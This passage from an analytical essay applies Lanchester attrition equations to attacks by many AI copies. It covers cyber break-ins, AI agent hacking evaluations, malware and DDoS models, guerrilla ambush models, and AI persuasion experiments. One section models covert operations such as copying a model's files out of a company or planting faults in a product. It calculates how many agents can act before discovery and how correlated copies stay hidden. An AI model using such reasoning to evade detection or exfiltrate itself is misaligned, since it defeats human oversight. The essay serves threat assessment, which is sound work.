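After the correction, a modest improvement in defence still offsets a very large number of attackers, so Lohn's broader conclusion holds. But the three improvements no longer have roughly equal effects. Doubling the number of layers is about fifty times as effective as either of the others, because it doubles the number of races the attacker has to win.

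### Sharing and repair

Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell each other what works, because defenders might overhear and fix the weakness. This is reasonable for rival criminal groups, but someone running many copies of one AI model has much less reason to keep one copy's discoveries from the others. Even unrelated models can benefit from each other's work. In a RAND test reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one AI model used the progress a different model had already made, which saved time and money.

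If 100,000 copies pool everything they gain and the defender repairs nothing, the whole group succeeds after only about 285 failed attempts. The defender would catch about 14 copies in that time, which would not change the outcome.

Lohn also leaves out an effect that helps the defender. When a company changes a stolen password or fixes a flaw after one attack, it shuts out every other attacker that relied on the same weakness. Suppose the copies share everything and make their attempts one at a time, but the defender repairs all the layers as soon as it detects any copy. The group then has to start again each time it loses a copy. With 100,000 copies it gets 100,000 starts and the same 99% chance of success as 100,000 separate campaigns, so in this idealised case repair exactly cancels the benefit of sharing.

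Real repairs take time, and this delay can matter more than the number of copies. Suppose all 100,000 copies make one independent attempt each hour and share the results. Each hour, some of them are almost certain to break the next layer, so all 15 layers fall in 15 hours. The defenders would detect thousands of attempts in the first hour. They could keep the attackers out if they repaired the broken layers within half a day, but not if repairs took a week.

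A defender that repairs slowly might still survive if the copies all tried the same approach and the first layer defeated it.

### What AI agents have achieved in tests

Lohn chose his 5% figures to illustrate the model. Tests of AI agents provide some evidence about real attackers, and the agents' results have improved very quickly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In later testing on the same network, 6 of 10 attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier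 projections*.

The institute then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest, which has stronger security and no route the designers had deliberately left open. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

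At $50 each, 100,000 campaigns would cost about $5 million, which many governments could afford. But one copy would nearly always be enough against a network like this one, so a large number of copies would help more in attacking many such networks at once.

These results don't show how the models would do against a network with people guarding it. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching, that safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the April tests, the models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

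The tests therefore resemble Lohn's model of a learning attacker with the chance of detection set to zero. Any attacker in that version of the model eventually gets through, so it predicts a high success rate. The result for 100,000 campaigns depends heavily on the chance of detection, which remains unmeasured. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

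### Comparisons with people

RAND's two studies show that estimating an AI attacker's ability from what people achieve with AI's help can be misleading. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects across the study were generally too small to rule out chance.

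Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program stalled.

The later study used newer models, and they acted on their own instead of advising someone. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that an estimate based on the first study would have badly underestimated AI agents within a few months.

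### Finding flaws and using them

An attacker has to find a weakness and then turn it into a working attack. AI may improve at these two tasks at different rates, which matters for the software-flaw model because it counts only flaws found. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on both tasks. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), based on about 15 tests that mostly measured the ability to build working attacks.

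The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws among 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, which several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

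A new model may therefore add few flaws to the list but make many more of the listed flaws usable. It could also make old flaws more dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Defenders have been using the same abilities. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

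Attackers may still find it easier than defenders to use AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses were new. In Lohn's terms, AI seems to have increased the number of attempts, *K*, more than the chance that a good defence fails, *p*. His first model suggests that this is manageable for an organisation with many sound layers of defence, but serious for one with two or three weak layers.

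### Malware in a physical battle

Attrition equations become useful again when a cyberattack weakens a force that is also fighting a physical battle. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) combines Lanchester's model with the equations epidemiologists use to model the spread of disease. *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles* (Yildiz, 2014) sets out that combined model in full and extends it.

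Malware is spreading among the defenders. S of them are vulnerable to it, I are infected, and R have a patch that protects them, so D = S + I + R. With A attackers, the equations are

dA/dt = −β(S + R) − β′I

dS/dt = −ξSI − ηSR − αA(S/D)

dI/dt = ξSI − ηIR − αA(I/D)

dR/dt = ηSR + ηIR − αA(R/D)

The spread rate ξ determines how quickly infected units pass on the malware, and the patch rate η determines how quickly patched units pass on the cure. The malware reduces an infected defender's effectiveness from β to β′, so the attackers suffer fewer losses, but it doesn't destroy any defenders. The last term in each of the final three equations represents aimed fire, which hits the three groups in proportion to their size. Adding those equations gives dD/dt = −αA. If no defenders are infected, the model becomes the square law.

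The infected share of the force grows as long as ξS is greater than ηR. Patching many units before the battle can therefore prevent an outbreak even if the malware spreads faster than the cure.

In one of Yildiz's examples, 1,000 defenders face 1,000 attackers, and each healthy defender is more than twice as effective as an attacker. Without malware, the defenders would win with about 742 survivors. The malware starts with one infected defender and reduces the effectiveness of each unit it infects by 90%. The defenders lose when η is 0.0002 but win when it is 0.0003.

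The spread rate matters much less than the patch rate. In battles between two otherwise equal forces that both had infected units, Yildiz gave one side 13% more units. Cutting that side's patch rate by 44% was enough to produce a draw. Making the malware spread 160 times faster through that side did slightly less harm. Malware that already infects almost every unit early in the battle gains little from spreading faster, whereas the patch rate determines how long units stay weakened.

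A cyberattack can also disable a whole force at once, for example by cutting its communications. Yildiz shows that under the square law, this reduces the defenders' advantage by

(β − β′)(D₁² − D₂²)

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of defenders at the start and end of the disruption. Suppose 1,000 defenders with a β of 0.5 face 1,000 attackers with an α of 0.3. The defenders' strength is 500,000 and the attackers' is 300,000, so the defenders begin with an advantage of 200,000. A cyberattack then reduces β to 0.05. If the defenders fall from 900 to 700 before they recover, they lose 144,000 of that advantage and still win. If they fall from 900 to 500, they lose 252,000 and the battle. The same cyberattack could achieve almost nothing during a lull in the fighting.

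These models fit a single piece of malware better than they fit an inventive AI attacker. Yildiz assumes that each unit has only one flaw and that a patch protects it for the rest of the battle. If AI copies kept finding new flaws, patched units would become vulnerable again, and the defenders would keep needing new patches. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018) also combines the two kinds of equation, using a Lanchester battle to illustrate what self-copying malware can do to a system with many parts.

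### Flooding attacks

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a service so much traffic that it can't respond to its real users. This kind of attack fits the attrition conditions much better than a break-in does, because an analyst can count the machines, each one adds traffic, and defenders can block them gradually until too few remain to overwhelm the service. In *Effects of a DDoS Attack on a Military Operation*, Kılıç (2018) simulated how such an attack could affect the casualties in a battle.

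The arithmetic resembles Hughes's salvo model, because only the traffic beyond what the defences can handle does damage. Suppose 100,000 machines each send 10 megabits a second, a total of 1,000 gigabits. If filters remove 60%, then 400 gigabits a second reach a service that can handle 500, and it keeps running. With 150,000 machines, 600 gigabits arrive and the service fails. If the defenders then block 5,000 machines an hour while the attacker adds 2,000, the attacker is down to 125,000 machines after a little over eight hours, and the service can run again.

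As with drones, A is the number of machines the attacker controls, and extra AI copies can help by directing those machines better. For example, the copies might disguise the traffic so that the filters remove only 40% of it, and then the original 100,000 machines would be enough to stop the service.

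## Estimating influence campaigns and covert operations

In a flooding attack, the defender can see the traffic and block the machines that send it. Hidden units are much harder to wear down, and a small hidden force can match a far larger one in the open. But if a single discovery would end the operation, each extra agent makes failure more likely. In an influence campaign, the attacker wants to win its targets over instead of destroying them.

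### Deitchman's ambush model

S. J. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) concerns guerrillas who attack regular troops. Kisi and Hirose's *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (1966) describes the typical situation, in which the guerrillas open fire on troops in full view and the troops can only fire back blindly into the area where they think the guerrillas are.

Suppose there are G hidden fighters and R regulars. The fighters aim, so the regulars' losses depend only on G. The regulars fire into an area, so the fighters' losses depend on both numbers:

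dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by g makes both right-hand sides −grRG, so

rR × dR/dt = g × dG/dt

The left-hand side is half the rate at which rR² changes. The quantity rR² − 2gG therefore keeps its starting value, and the sides are evenly matched when

rR² = 2gG

If g is 0.01 and r is 0.000001, 100 hidden fighters match about 1,414 regulars, and 200 match 2,000. Doubling the hidden force raises the number of regulars needed by only 41%.

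This assumes that the new fighters crowd into the same area. If the 200 fighters spread over twice the area, r halves and they match about 2,828 regulars. AI copies that hide on twice as many computers are closer to the spread-out case, so an analyst should find out whether extra copies would share hiding places or find new ones.

Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, writes the equations to separate two advantages of hiding. In the example with 100 fighters, each regular is initially only a hundredth as effective as a fighter. Under the square law, that difference alone would mean that 1,000 regulars were needed to match the fighters. The regulars' fire also becomes less effective as the number of fighters falls, which multiplies the requirement by √2, to 1,414.

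Kress also describes a version in which the regulars can see some of the fighters. With no information, they need twice the effectiveness the square law requires. They need about 65% more than the square law requires if they can see a tenth of the fighters, and less than 25% more if they can see half. He concludes that a small increase in firepower is generally worth more than the same proportional increase in information.

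That conclusion depends on his equations, which give the regulars full effectiveness at the start even if they can't see anyone. In the equations, information therefore matters only as the fighters' numbers fall. It could matter far more against a well-hidden force. If perfect information made each regular as effective as a fighter, 100 regulars could match the 100 fighters, instead of 1,414.

### When fighting creates new enemies

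A government that fires at guerrillas living among civilians may create more guerrillas. In a model Kress describes, the government aims some of its fire using good information, and the rest hits people at random. Some of the civilians this fire harms, or their relatives, then join the guerrillas.

Suppose one person joins the insurgency for every four civilians harmed, and insurgents are a tiny share of the population. If 20 of every 100 shots are based on good information, those 20 remove 20 insurgents. The other 80 harm civilians and produce 20 recruits, so the insurgency doesn't shrink. Sending twice as many troops doubles both the removals and the recruits, so it doesn't help. In general, if each civilian harmed produces θ recruits on average, the government can't eliminate the insurgency with an army of any size unless more than θ/(1 + θ) of its shots are based on good information.

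The government's information may also get worse as the insurgency shrinks, because the remaining members are harder to find in the population. When Kress includes this effect in the model, the government can hold the insurgency at a low level but never eliminate it.

In *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025) drop the assumption that recruitment rises steadily with harm. In one version of their model, recruitment rises to a peak and then falls, as people become too frightened or exhausted to join, or start to blame the insurgents. The conflict can then have several balance points, or cycle, with each side dominant in turn. Under some conditions, increasing its firepower causes the government to lose.

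In the simulated example, raising the insurgents' effectiveness by about 5% was enough to break the cycle and defeat the government. The numbers are illustrative, but no one has estimated α or β from battle records to within 5%. If a real conflict behaved this way, an analyst with the right equations could still not know who would win.

Civilians can also affect how well each side fights. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (Zuparic, Shelyag and colleagues, 2022) divides them into supporters of each side and neutrals, and increases each side's combat effectiveness as its support grows. In a model like this, a successful influence campaign raises the attacker's combat effectiveness, α, without adding units.

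### Operations that end when someone discovers them

Secret operations often depend on nobody noticing until they are complete. Examples might include copying a model's files out of a company, or placing faults in a product before its release. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of exposing the operation, independently of the others. With N agents, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.999^N

If the operation's value is proportional to the number of agents, N, but falls to zero on exposure, its expected value is N × 0.999^N. The last column of the table shows this in units of one agent's work.

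| Agents | Chance of exposure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 149 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.5 |

If each agent carries a 0.1% risk of exposing the operation, the best size is about 1,000 agents, or one divided by that risk. An operation that needed at least 5,000 agents would stay secret less than 1% of the time. If the attacker cut the risk to 0.01% per agent, it could use about 10,000.

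The risk per agent needs a time period. If 0.1% is the risk per week, 1,000 agents working for ten weeks are as likely to expose the operation as 10,000 working for one week. As with detecting intruders in a network, this risk is probably the least certain input, and it has a large effect on the answer.

Copies of one model may not have independent risks of exposure. If 10,000 copies form 100 groups, and the members of each group either all stay hidden or all give themselves away, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%. If all 10,000 form a single such group, it falls to 0.1%. Shared behaviour can therefore help keep an operation secret, although it is a handicap in a break-in. But a shared habit, such as a turn of phrase or a pattern of logins, could let an investigator who has caught one copy find all the others.

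Exposure may not end the operation if the agents can pose as ordinary users. Suppose 1,000 AI copies run separate social media accounts, and each has a 0.1% chance of being discovered per day. If finding one account reveals nothing about the rest, the attacker loses about one account a day and can replace it. Losses are then gradual again, so an attrition model with resupply becomes reasonable.

Having many such accounts can still expose them as a group. Suppose a platform has 100 million real users and a detector that flags 90% of AI accounts and 0.1% of real ones. With 10,000 AI accounts, it flags 9,000 of them and 100,000 real people. Deleting every flagged account would harm about 11 real users for each AI account removed, and some of those users might turn against the platform, much as harmed civilians do in Kress's model. With a million AI accounts, the detector flags 900,000 of them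 and still 100,000 real people, so mass deletion starts to look worthwhile.

### Competing for supporters

Kress mentions that Lanchester models have spread to advertising, where companies compete for customers. A common version follows the share of the market that buys from one company. Call that share x, the company's advertising A and its rival's D, with α and β as the rates at which each unit of advertising wins over the other side's customers:

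dx/dt = αA(1 − x) − βDx

The first term is the customers the company gains and the second is those it loses. The share stops changing when the two are equal, at

x = αA / (αA + βD)

In this model, a company's market share is its strength under the linear law divided by the combined strength of both companies. If the two are equally strong, each gets half the market. From there, doubling one company's strength raises its share to 67%, a tenfold increase raises it to 91%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 99%.

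The advertising model keeps Lanchester's idea that each side's losses depend on the other side's effort and effectiveness. As with area fire, those losses also depend on how many customers the losing side has. But customers, unlike soldiers, don't do the fighting, so losing them doesn't reduce a company's advertising. They also move to the other side instead of disappearing, and they can come back. If one company stops advertising, it gradually loses its share to a rival that continues, so a temporary advantage in numbers never produces a permanent win.

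The formula probably exaggerates what a very large A can achieve in political influence. People read a limited number of messages a day, so once an attacker's messages fill a feed, additional ones only replace the attacker's earlier ones. Many people may also never see the messages. If only a tenth of the population sees them, the campaign can directly win over at most a tenth, however many copies are writing.

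### Experiments on AI persuasion

The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from large British experiments by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. In the studies of opinion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, had a text conversation with an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

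In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people across 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The experiment compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

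| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, trained differently but thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

A small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model, trained to predict which reply would persuade best, helped choose its replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so an attacker with modest computing power might still have a high α. However, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

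A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win, across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

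| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters. These limits also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Tripling the number of claims came with only about 43% more persuasion, which suggests diminishing returns even within a single conversation. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

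Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An analyst who adds forgetting to the advertising model shouldn't assume a constant rate. At a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months would leave 83% of the effect after one month, about twice the share that the 2025 experiment found. The two studies used different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

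Changing people's opinions and getting them to act are separate problems. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses in two experiments in which AI asked people to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

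An estimate that predicts protests, donations or votes from shifts in opinion could be badly wrong in either direction. Signing a petition is easier than most political action.

Warning people may reduce these effects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned people to see a general warning or no warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and found that the warning helped protect them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. People may need to know that the AI is trying to persuade them as well as that it is an AI.

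### More copies or better messages

In all the British experiments, each participant talked to one AI at a time. The gains came from training, instructions and the amount of information in each conversation, so the experiments provide evidence about α but almost none about A.

Extra copies could help by making an opinion look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated agents that imitate how human groups behave. An attacker could use them to fake a local movement or make a fringe view seem normal, which a single account can't do, however well written its posts are.

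Small experiments suggest that agreement among AI agents sways people to some extent. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several that shared a position. The groups of agents put more social pressure on people and shifted their opinions further. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second agent to the conversation as a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when this agent gave in to the arguments than when it held out.

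These results show that a second or third voice can make a message more persuasive, but they aren't evidence that a thousandth voice does, or that the effect grows with the square of the number of agents. I expect the effect to level off quickly, since a person who already believes that everyone agrees has little reason to be swayed by more agreement.

More copies can also reach more people, but only until they have reached everyone willing to talk. The conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI typically lasted 14 minutes, so one copy could hold about 100 a day, one after another. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and 1% of them would agree to talk. About 5,000 copies could speak to all 500,000 in a day, and a million copies would reach no more people than that.

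If those 500,000 conversations were as effective as the ones in the follow-up survey, they would shift average national opinion by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale, an effect that would fall to 0.02 points several months later. But at the higher rate from the petition experiments, they could produce nearly 100,000 extra signatures. A campaign could therefore put considerable pressure on a government without changing public opinion. The opinion and signature estimates are both probably too high, because the researchers paid their participants.

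A campaign is therefore likely to run short of people who will listen before it runs short of copies. In the petition experiments, all eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared raised signing by between 16 and 24 points. Because the strategies differed so little, the researchers suggested that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. An attacker that already controlled a popular chatbot would have a great advantage, because users come to the chatbot on their own.

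The value of a copy also varies by location. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes AI swarms as a plausible near-future escalation whose full capabilities are still emerging. It notes that a lack of training data in some languages may limit fully autonomous campaigns. The same lack can weaken the defences, so an analyst who lowers α for those countries should also reconsider β.

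### Signs of a misapplied attrition estimate

An attrition estimate needs a loss rate that someone could in principle measure, such as accounts closed per day or drones shot down per hour, because without one the value of α is arbitrary. An analyst who claims that a million copies would "overwhelm" public debate needs to say what each copy removes and how quickly. If the answer is "trust", the analyst also needs to explain how to count it and what happens when it reaches zero.

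If losing a random tenth of the attacker's agents would hardly affect a secret operation, but one agent confessing to a newspaper would end the operation, the analyst should estimate the chance of a confession instead of the number of surviving agents.

Attrition models also go wrong when the target can change sides. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each. If one group kills 100 of the other's members, it leads by 1,000 to 900. If it persuades them to join, it leads by 1,100 to 900, and under the square law with equal effectiveness its advantage in strength is 49% instead of 23%. Unlike casualties, those 100 people may also change back. An estimate that counts them as casualties therefore understates the group's advantage at first and may overstate it later.
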